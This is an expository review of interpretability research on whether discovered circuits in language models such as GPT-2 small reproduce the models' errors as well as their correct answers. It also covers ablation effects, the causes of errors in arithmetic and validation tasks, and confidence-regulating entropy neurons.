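ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easier and harder sets of school science questions from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The greater-than task is missing because earlier work found that GPT-2 small's top answer on it is always correct, leaving no errors to reproduce.

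All of these models are small by current standards, and every answer is a single token from a fixed list.

For IOI and docstring, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand and circuits found by automated methods. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect and keeps the connections with the largest effects. Edge Pruning, which they ran only on IOI, learns a gate for each connection and closes as many gates as it can while keeping the divergence low. They configured all three methods to match the model's whole output distribution, even where the model is wrong, and none uses the correct answers. On the six benchmark settings, they used only EAP-IG.

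The IOI and docstring circuits were run under three kinds of ablation. Mean ablation replaces activations with their average values, resampling replaces them with values from one altered prompt, and optimal ablation replaces them with fitted constants. On IOI, the altered prompt may have a different object and place as well as different names.

### The gap on indirect object identification

| IOI circuit | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resampling | Error agreement, resampling |
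|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduce 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The published circuit, which has an $F$ of 0.956, reproduces fewer of these errors than a coin toss would, because it chooses the right name on 84.8% of the prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one.

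Overall agreement barely reflects how many of the model's errors a circuit reproduces. In the pool of 100,000 prompts, the published circuit would disagree with the model on about 500 of the 99,116 prompts that the model gets right and about 750 of the 884 that it gets wrong, which gives 98.8% agreement overall. Agreement would be 98.6% if the circuit reproduced none of the errors and 99.5% if it reproduced all of them, so a researcher who saw only the 98.8% figure could not tell which of these circuits they had.

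Resampling raises error agreement and lowers correct agreement for all four circuits. Some of the rise may be noise, because activity from an unrelated prompt disturbs the choice between two names and moves agreement toward 50%, which is an increase for a circuit that started at 15%. Optimal ablation, which uses constants trained to bring the outputs close to the model's, has the opposite effect on the published circuit, whose error agreement falls to 10.0%. Under optimal ablation, every circuit keeps more than 99% of the correct choices, but error agreement ranges from 8.1% to 44.0%.

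### Rare errors and training on them

The simplest explanation is that the discovery data contain too few errors. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues used for discovery wrong, so a method could fail to account for those errors with almost no effect on its average.

But the gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma-2 2B gets 430 of the 1,119 ARC-Challenge discovery questions wrong, or 38.4%. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduces 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors, and a gap remains at most other circuit sizes. The gap doesn't show up in the usual averages. The circuits for this model and task have a CMD of 0.055, where 0 is best.

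The choice of objective doesn't explain the gap either, since all the automated IOI circuits came from methods that target the model's own distribution. On an error prompt, that distribution gives the wrong name the higher probability, but if the two names' probabilities are close, reversing their order may add very little to the KL divergence.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with ACDC on IOI in which they raised the weight of errors to half of the total in the objective. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At these rates, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers across the pool of 100,000 prompts, or roughly 31 correct answers lost for each error gained. Because giving the same errors more weight could make a method fit those particular prompts, they also tried a discovery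 set with 500 different errors and 500 correct examples. This gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement, both higher than with the reweighted errors, but correct agreement was still 7.3 percentage points below its original level.

These experiments show that the composition of the discovery data matters. They also show that running ACDC, at least in this form, on plenty of both kinds of prompt is not enough to find a circuit that handles both well.

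### Close calls

Errors may also be hard to reproduce because they tend to have small margins. If a model prefers the wrong name by only 0.1 logits, a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to reverse the choice, whereas reversing a 3-logit preference for the right name takes a much larger inaccuracy. A circuit with no bias toward either name could therefore reproduce right answers much more often than wrong ones because the model's right answers have wider margins.

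To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's. The margin here is the gap between the logits of the model's two highest-ranked candidates. On IOI, they found partners for 805 of the 884 errors.

| IOI circuit, matched prompts | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 94.9% | 14.8% |
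| ACDC | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The gap remains for all four circuits under all three ablations. The smallest is 21.6 percentage points, for EAP-IG under resampling. On these matched prompts, the published circuit under mean ablation chooses the right name 94.9% of the time when the model is right and 85.2% of the time when the model is wrong, so its answer depends only slightly on the model's. The circuit consistently favors the right name, whereas random errors would reverse the model's right and wrong answers about equally often.

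The science questions give different results. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduces 80.0% of all correct choices but only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors'. It reproduces 54.9% of the errors, so matching by margin reverses the gap. The circuit is poor at reproducing close calls, whether right or wrong, and nothing suggests that it favours the right answer. Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Easy falls in between. Its circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the connections have gaps of 15.3 to 21.2 points after matching. On subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be suitably matched with correct answers, which is too few to conclude much.

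*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* provides independent evidence that scores on individual prompts can make a circuit look worse than it is when the model's own preference is weak. The paper examines normalised faithfulness for one prompt at a time. This score divides by how much the model's preference changes between the original and the altered prompt. If that change is close to zero, even a small discrepancy between circuit and model produces a huge score. On one verb agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. The raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's preference changed little. The paper concludes that such extreme scores are largely harmless.

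This is a good reason to distrust a ratio on a single prompt, including prompts the model gets wrong, where its preference for the right answer is negative and often close to zero. It does not explain the IOI result, because calculating agreement involves no division and the comparison between matched prompts already accounts for weak preferences.

### Raising the score without explaining the errors

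A circuit can also reach higher error agreement without containing any more of what caused the errors. When Zhang and colleagues filled in the excluded components with activity from prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, error agreement rose on IOI. They then tried a much cruder change, adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name. This reproduced at least as many errors as the first method and lost about as many correct answers.

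The constant is the same on every prompt, so it contains no information about which prompts the model gets wrong. It reverses the circuit's closest decisions, some of which happen to be on prompts the model gets wrong. If a proposed improvement does no better than such a constant, its higher score is weak evidence that it captures a cause. Adding 63 omitted parts to the published IOI circuit does much better than a constant.

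Zhang and colleagues tested a similar correction on ARC-Challenge with Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They fitted a fixed adjustment for each candidate answer to a circuit with about 2% of the model's connections, then tested it on 169 held-out questions. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had apparently favoured some answer letters more than the model does. Some of the disagreement on errors therefore came from this bias rather than from missing knowledge about errors, and the bias had also lowered agreement on correct answers. Because the adjustment comes from outside the circuit, it doesn't explain how the model itself balances the letters.

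### A docstring circuit that reproduces errors

On the docstring task, a 500-connection circuit found by EAP-IG reproduces 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation. Under resampling, both rates are 66.3%. Guessing among the 14 candidates would match about 7%. Automated discovery can therefore find a circuit that reproduces many of the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

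A researcher using the usual score, $F$, would have passed over the EAP-IG circuit, which scores 0.651 under mean ablation. The published eight-head docstring circuit scores an almost perfect 1.017, but it reproduces 77.1% of the model's correct answers and only 35.8% of its errors. Because the model errs on more than a third of the prompts, the EAP-IG circuit agrees with it more often overall, on about 67% of prompts against 62% for the published circuit.

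It is not clear why EAP-IG succeeds here. About a third of the discovery prompts were errors, but that does not seem to explain it on its own, because the share was even higher for Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Challenge, where a gap remained. The result also depends on the ablation method. Under optimal ablation, the same 500 connections reproduce about 90% of the correct answers but 60.0% of the errors, so a gap of about 30 points returns.

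The gap between correct agreement and error agreement can shrink because a circuit gets worse at reproducing the model's right answers. When Zhang and colleagues switched the published docstring circuit from mean ablation to resampling, its gap shrank from 41.3 points to 8.2, mostly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Error agreement rose only slightly, from 35.8% to 38.9%.

### How ablation changes the circuit's inputs

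The ablation has so much influence because it changes the residual stream, which changes the inputs to the kept components. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

Suppose a neuron in a feedforward block is active only when its input is above 4. In the intact model, components inside the circuit contribute 3 to that input and components outside it contribute 2, so the neuron is active. If the ablation reduces the outside contribution to 0, the input falls to 3 and the neuron is inactive. The neuron is in the circuit and the researcher did not ablate it, but it no longer behaves as it does in the intact model, and this also affects later components.

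uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso saw a vivid case of this on the docstring task. In seven of the ten worst examples they found, the replacement activity came from the same altered prompt, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" as the next argument, although the word did not appear in the prompt it was supposed to complete. On a prompt that the model gets wrong, an answer like this would count as a different wrong answer.

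Replacement values can each be ordinary and still combine into an unusual state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural internal states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that the same thing happens for nearly any shape if a researcher swaps coordinates often enough. They also measured such departures in real models for three common intervention methods. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore the direction the state moved in. Others can activate pathways that the model does not use on natural inputs.

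Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether interventions that produce the expected answer do so through abnormal activity. After each successful intervention, they ran the model again and forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with that answer. An answer that depended on abnormal activity should then weaken. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside the normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement were suspicious when they used a trained intervention and barred it from the directions that normally carry the answer.

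That is reassuring about ordinary patching in small models. But when Liu and Chen tested the check by planting hidden pathways in models, it worked poorly if every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was abnormal. Their interventions also replace the activity at one position in one layer, while running a circuit alone replaces most of the model's attention heads or connections at once, so the rate may not be as low there.

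### When the score favours the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues studied whether altered inputs can mislead a researcher choosing between two circuits. All six authors also worked on the study of error agreement, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

They ran four automated methods on IOI, greater-than, docstring and a task in which GPT-2 small completes an acronym. Each method ran 30 times per task and returned circuits with the same number of parts as the published circuit for that task. For every pair of circuits from the same method and task, they compared the ranking by KL divergence on 100 prompts with the ranking by agreement rate on 100 others. Agreement meant giving the intact model's answer, right or wrong, except on greater-than, where any later year counted. Misranking is their term for cases where the circuit with the better KL score has the lower agreement rate.

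Under resampling, KL divergence was wrong about agreement in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. A score unrelated to agreement would be wrong about half the time, so KL divergence is a useful but unreliable guide. The logit difference and the probability difference had similar error rates.

Most of these mistakes make little difference. In the 959 misranked pairs, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. On IOI, each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so 0.67 points is a difference of two runs in 300. Another sample of prompts could easily reverse a difference that small. Large losses are more common when the ablation is harsher. With zeros as replacement values, 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs had a loss of at least 5 points.

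The choice of ablation method alone can change how circuits rank. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping parts of the published ones for other components, without using a discovery method. On the greater-than task, KL divergence misranked 4.4% of these circuit pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. The circuits and the agreement rates used as the standard were the same in both cases.

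To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL divergence misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They replaced some of the substituted values on connections outside the circuits with signals recorded from the intact model, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of signals that made KL divergence favour the better circuit on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component.

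This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong ranking, but weaker evidence that any particular signal does. The search drew sets of connections at random, tried up to 50 per case, and had no matched controls. Restoring signals also brings both circuits closer to the full model, which might reverse some rankings regardless of what the signals carry.

These results also do not measure whether circuits reproduce the model's errors. At GPT-2 small's error rate, 100 IOI prompts contain about one error, so the agreement rate there almost entirely reflects right answers. The results relate to errors indirectly, because a researcher who selects circuits by KL divergence can choose a circuit that is less disrupted by the replacement values over one that reproduces more of the model's answers.

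### What to report

Under resampling ablation, the published IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 99% of prompts in the test by Geng and colleagues but on about 91% in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The circuit is nominally the same, but one test ran it as 963 connections on prompts with a single order of names, and the other ran it as 26 heads at particular positions on 15 templates in both orders.

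*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a discovered circuit on a copying task. One keeps only the connections that the method selected, while the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second. Comparisons between a circuit made of heads and a circuit made of connections, as in the IOI results above, are therefore only approximate.

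Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts by whether the full model is right before evaluating any circuit, and using the same division throughout. They also recommend reporting correct agreement and error agreement separately, with the number of prompts behind each, the size of the circuit and the ablation used. If a discovery method can produce circuits of different sizes, they suggest plotting both rates against size. The plot shows whether error agreement is low at every size or only at the one the researcher chose, and whether a shrinking gap between the rates comes from reproducing more errors or fewer right answers.

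They treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour, since even the constant added to the repeated name reproduced some of the errors.

The test also requires enough errors, because with the 56 errors on subtraction, a single prompt changes the rate by almost 2 percentage points. The answers also have to be short and come from a fixed list, because if the output is several paragraphs long, a researcher first has to decide when two wrong answers are the same.

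## What the missing parts do when a model gets an answer wrong

A model's errors could be noise, meaning many small disturbances that add up differently on each prompt and sometimes make the answer wrong. No compact explanation could reproduce such errors. But if the same parts of the model cause many errors, a researcher should be able to find those parts, add them back to the circuit and reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the published IOI circuit.

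### Restoring heads to the circuit

The published circuit consists of 26 head outputs, each at one position in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues looked for more outputs to restore to their real values. They defined 25 positions, such as the right name, the repeated name and the final word. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 3,600 combinations of head and position, of which 3,574 are not in the circuit.

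The search adds outputs in rounds. In each round, gradients give a rough estimate of how much each missing output would help. The search then actually restores the most promising ones, singly, in pairs and in groups of up to 16, and keeps the set with the highest score:

$$J(C) = A_{\mathrm{err}}(C) - 8\left[A_{\mathrm{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\mathrm{ok}}(C) - 0.005\right]_+ - \lambda P(C)$$

Here $C_0$ is the published circuit, $C$ is the extended one, and $P$ is the average number of restored outputs per prompt. The subscript + means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. Correct agreement can therefore fall by half a percentage point without penalty, but each further point lost cancels eight points of error agreement. The last term penalises circuit size. At the higher of the two values of $\lambda$ they tried, 0.002, a restored output has to bring back about one of the 463 errors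 in the training data to be worth adding.

This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best step available in each round, regardless of how that affects later steps, so it can miss a better combination. Zhang and colleagues then pruned the result to 63 additions, the smallest extension they could find that kept at least 90% of the gain in error agreement.

The extended circuit was tested on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 small gets wrong. Extending the circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement with the model's correct answers from 99.3% to 98.9%. It reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct matches, so its total agreement with the model rose by only 31 prompts.

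Restoring any part of the model might bring a circuit closer to the model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested random additions with a matched structure. Error agreement for these ranged from 17.3% to 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. By that measure, about 15 of the 61 points gained come from restoring any part of the model, and the rest from restoring these particular outputs. A constant bias toward the wrong name, tuned to lose about as many correct answers as the extension does, reached only 20.4%. Under resampling ablation, the extension again raised error agreement, from 40.9% to 60.9%, and this time it also improved correct agreement.

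The number of correct matches lost is less certain. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit in the objective. A loss of that size on the main test would be about 219 correct matches, more than the 137 errors gained. The experiment is good evidence that particular parts of the model cause many of its errors, but weaker evidence that a compact circuit can reproduce errors and right answers together.

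### Two routes to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions lead to the 137 new errors. In most cases the object in the sentence plays a part.

On the hospital prompt ("Courtney gave a bone to"), the S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from "Courtney". In the extended circuit, other heads also pass on information about the bone. This changes how the S-inhibition heads respond to the repetition, which in turn changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

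To test this route, the researchers patched only the changed part of the S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the published circuit, leaving the keys and the copied information unchanged. The published circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts, so its own name movers can make these errors when they receive the changed signal.

They also tested the object directly by replacing the information that the added heads carry from its position with what those heads would carry if the word were "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those repairs disappeared. So the object acts largely by weakening the suppression of the repeated name, though the other 39 repairs must have happened some other way. The experiment does not show which property of an object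 matters, though uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected romantic objects.

The other route begins at the right name. Suppose the right answer is Katie and the model answers Vanessa. Five heads in the first layer change the vector at "Katie", and later feedforward blocks build on the change. As a result, the name movers compute a different key for "Katie". The ordinary name movers attend to "Katie" less and so raise its logit less, while the negative name movers attend to it more and lower its logit further. Patching the changed keys at the right name into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at either occurrence of the wrong name reproduced none.

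The two totals, 120 and 35, add up to more than 137, so at least 18 errors can arise by either route alone. Two of the five first-layer heads were already in the published circuit, where they detect the repeated name at its second occurrence. A list of important heads can therefore include a head that helps cause an error but omit the part of its activity that contributes to the error.

All of this applies only to the errors that the search recovered. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225, and those may have other causes or may really be noise.

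### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

IOI errors arise when other parts of the model interfere with a mechanism that usually works, but some mechanisms are unreliable even without interference. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama-3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the later feedforward blocks produce the answer.

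Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the logits of answers that fit it. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit, a remainder after division or two identical numbers. No single neuron computes 158, but it gets the highest logit because many rules raise it at once. For example, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 would together raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178, and other rules would have to put 158 above the other two.

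Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each operation and matched 91% of them to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule applies to from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The remaining rules were often enough for the model to answer correctly.

This collection of rules still fails on some prompts. Llama-3 8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. They first considered whether too few rules apply to the prompts it gets wrong, but those prompts had *more* applicable neurons on average. They then added up how much the applicable neurons support the right answer. For an answer $r$ to a prompt $x$, this support is

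$$S(r \mid x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, v_n(r)$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n(r)$ is how much the neuron raises the logit of $r$ per unit of activation. Support for the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts the model got wrong, and they conclude that this weak support is the main reason for the errors.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The difference was small, and the sum covers only the right answer, but whether the model answers 168 instead of 158 also depends on the support for 168. The circuit was also found using only correctly answered prompts, and its faithfulness of 0.96 measures how well it preserves the logit of the right answer. The rules make it easy to see how a model could give a wrong number close to the right one, but the comparison doesn't show that these neurons produce the particular wrong numbers the model gives.

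### Checking that the numbers match

A different failure occurs when models check arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions and had them complete a statement about whether each solution was valid. Each problem adds two single-digit numbers. Some solutions have an error only in the sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others repeat the wrong number in the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

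| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Each figure is the percentage of prompt pairs in which the model rejects the wrong solution and accepts the matching correct one. The model specialised for mathematics is the best at catching an error that appears in one place, but the worst when the same error appears in two places. Yet all four models computed the sums in these prompts with 100% accuracy when they had to complete the equation themselves.

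The circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found explain the difference. They rely on what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer. Some attend strongly when the digits match, and others when they differ. This lets the circuits reject "16" followed by "13", but the heads can't distinguish "16" followed by "16" from a correct solution.

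When a model read a solution with the same error in both places, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with patterns from a solution whose numbers disagree. Replacing the patterns of two to six heads per model was enough to raise accuracy significantly. But the researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, not that they do so alone at their normal strength.

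Qwen-2.5-1.5B does compute the correct sum, but too late for its consistency heads to use. These heads make their comparison in the middle layers, while a probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the activity from layer 22 to layer 1, so that the sum was available in time, accuracy on solutions with the same error in both places rose by about 81 points. Phi-3-Mini also fits this account. It was the best at catching these errors and the only model whose middle layers already held much information about the correct sum.

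### Three kinds of error

When a model chooses a wrong answer, that answer has more total support than the right one. The right answer may have less support than on similar prompts the model gets right, because the mechanism that normally produces the right answer is only weakly active. The wrong answer may have more support than usual, because a separate mechanism overrides the normal one. Or both may have about their usual support, if the choice between them is always close.

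**The success mechanism runs too weakly.** An explanation of success also explains these errors if it says what the mechanism's strength depends on. The validation errors are an extreme case, because the signal that the numbers disagree is missing entirely. If we know that a model rejects solutions by comparing digits, we can predict that it will accept a solution with the same error in both places. We would wrongly predict that it rejects this solution if we thought it checked the sum, even though the two explanations agree on many other solutions.

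The arithmetic rules could also be enough if their summed support predicted errors well, but so far that support differs only slightly between prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For IOI, the published explanation includes the step that goes wrong, the suppression of the repeated name, but not what weakens that step, so it can't predict which prompts will produce the error.

The information needed for the right answer may still be present in the model even when the mechanism fails to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. A probe on the final layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. But a probe cannot show why the model didn't use the value. Information about an error may also play no part in causing it. In *Hidden Error Awareness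 in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes could tell wrong from right reasoning very accurately, but four interventions based on what the probes detected failed to correct the errors. Copying internal activity from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning reduced accuracy to zero.

**A separate mechanism overrides the success mechanism.** In this case, explaining how the model succeeds is usually not enough to explain its errors. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on long chains of simple steps, such as keeping track of a state through 50 actions. Apart from some basic heads that every answer needs, the heads behind right and wrong predictions were almost entirely different. On prompts the model had got wrong, switching off any one of four error-driving heads raised the average probability of the right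 token by about 0.6. The heads that then produced the right answer overlapped 93% with those behind ordinary right answers. The success mechanism was intact, but the error-driving heads had suppressed it. Looking for a circuit only on prompts the model gets right would give no reason to include those heads.

Overriding heads do not account for every mistake in these tasks. Even when Li and colleagues gave their correction method the exact location of each error, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over seven tasks rose only from 41.7% to 61.3%.

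It can also be hard to tell an overridden mechanism from a weak one. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied code completions that require closing the right number of brackets. GPT-2 XL got every case wrong when three or four were needed. Scaling up the outputs of ten reliable heads by a factor of at most 2 raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Rai and colleagues conclude that unreliable components had been outweighing the reliable ones. But strengthening the reliable heads would also work if they were too weak. Switching off a head that drives the error, as Li and colleagues did, is better evidence of an override.

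Sometimes the overriding mechanism is also active on correct prompts, so a thorough explanation of success can include it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) traced errors in which a model gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the middle of a long calculation but does the rest correctly. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers push toward a minus whichever sign the model is writing. When the model correctly writes a plus, another late layer outweighs them. When that layer fails to outweigh them, the model writes a minus by default. An explanation of the correct plus signs would show how this error can arise if it included the two layers that push toward a minus, but not if it included only the layer that outweighs them.

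The choice between answers is always close. An explanation of success can predict which prompts will be near-ties and which answers will compete, but it can predict the winner only if its error is smaller than the gap between them. This is why circuits for the science questions could fail to reproduce the model's answer when the choice was close, whether that answer was right or wrong.

In arithmetic, near-ties follow a pattern, though they can look like noise. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined the mistakes that models made on 10,000 addition problems. Two kinds of mistake, misaligning the digits of the two numbers and carrying incorrectly, accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. In the carrying mistakes, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 23 + 46, for example,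 the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway answers 79 instead of 69. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside a model. It reports that when the model makes an addition error, its internal activity usually still encodes the correct column sum, but the carry goes wrong, mostly near the boundary between carrying and not carrying. An explanation of how the model carries correctly would already show which columns are at risk.

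Multiplication doesn't follow this pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right end of the answer usually still had the correct parity, while wrong digits further left were more often off by one.

In many errors, the model scores the wrong answer far above the right one. Agarwal and colleagues studied sign errors and found that the same late layers write both the right and the wrong signs, often with a large margin between the sign the model writes and the other one. The median margin in Phi-4 was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one. An intervention that flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B on one task changed almost none in Phi-4.

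## Confidence, hedging and rare outputs

Two output distributions can have the same top answer but very different probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Sara" a logit of 2 and "Courtney" a logit of 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Sara then has a probability of 88% and Courtney 12%. Halving both logits changes these to 73% and 27%. Sara is still the top answer, but Courtney now appears more than twice as often in sampled replies.

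Lower confidence can reduce the training loss. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 when the next word is Sara, and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.31 when it is Courtney. This reduces the average loss if Courtney is right more than about 19% of the time. Training can therefore favour a component that lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers.

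### Neurons that change confidence

Each of the thousands of neurons in a feedforward block adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer whose vectors are unusually long but barely change any logit directly. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and in the example above it rises from 0.37 to 0.58 nats.

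GPT-2 small computes 50,257 logits from a 768-dimensional vector. About a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. These neurons affect the output through layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation just before the model computes its logits. When a neuron adds length in one of these directions, the divisor grows, which shrinks the rest of the vector and all the logits. If the addition doubles the vector's length, a gap of 2 between two logits becomes a gap of 1.

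To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the loss changed, first letting the divisor adjust and then holding it fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but holding the divisor fixed removed much of the entropy neurons' effect. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where these neurons must also work in some other way.

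Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. When the researchers capped its activity at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose much more on some tokens where it had been confident but wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity kept the loss from spiking.

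The same neuron responds to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. Capping the neuron during the second pass reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%. Disabling three of the attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its level on the first pass. The heads that let the model copy the passage correctly therefore also activate a neuron that makes it less confident in the copy. An explanation of how the model copies text could include those heads and leave out the neuron.

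Stolfo and colleagues also found a second group, which they called token-frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in ordinary text. They studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. When this model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble the overall token frequencies. One neuron moves the output closer to those frequencies by lowering the logits of common tokens, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

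Several of the usual methods miss entropy neurons. An analysis that divides a logit among components normally holds the final rescaling fixed, so it assigns these neurons a contribution of almost zero. Answer agreement also misses them, whether the answer is right or wrong, because dividing every logit by the same number can't change their order. KL divergence and the logit difference both detect the change, but the logit difference can't distinguish a circuit that lacks an entropy neuron from one whose name movers are too strong. The published IOI circuit leaves all the feedforward blocks in place, so it includes any entropy neurons without explaining them.

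Later work supports this account but shows it is incomplete. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), disabling the top three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy far more than the loss. Versions of the model without layer normalisation have no divisor for the neurons to act on, and they are overconfident. But when the researchers disabled the three neurons in every version, the entropies matched while the losses still differed by about 2%, so something besides these neurons must contribute to the overconfidence.

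Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace the effect of token frequency to a single direction in the matrix that produces the logits. They found it in models from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters by fitting the matrix to the logarithms of token frequencies, without running the models at all. They argue that a token-frequency neuron, or any other component, shifts a model toward common tokens only to the extent that it writes in this direction. The output for a token $w$ then splits into two factors:

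$$P(w) \propto P_{\mathrm{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

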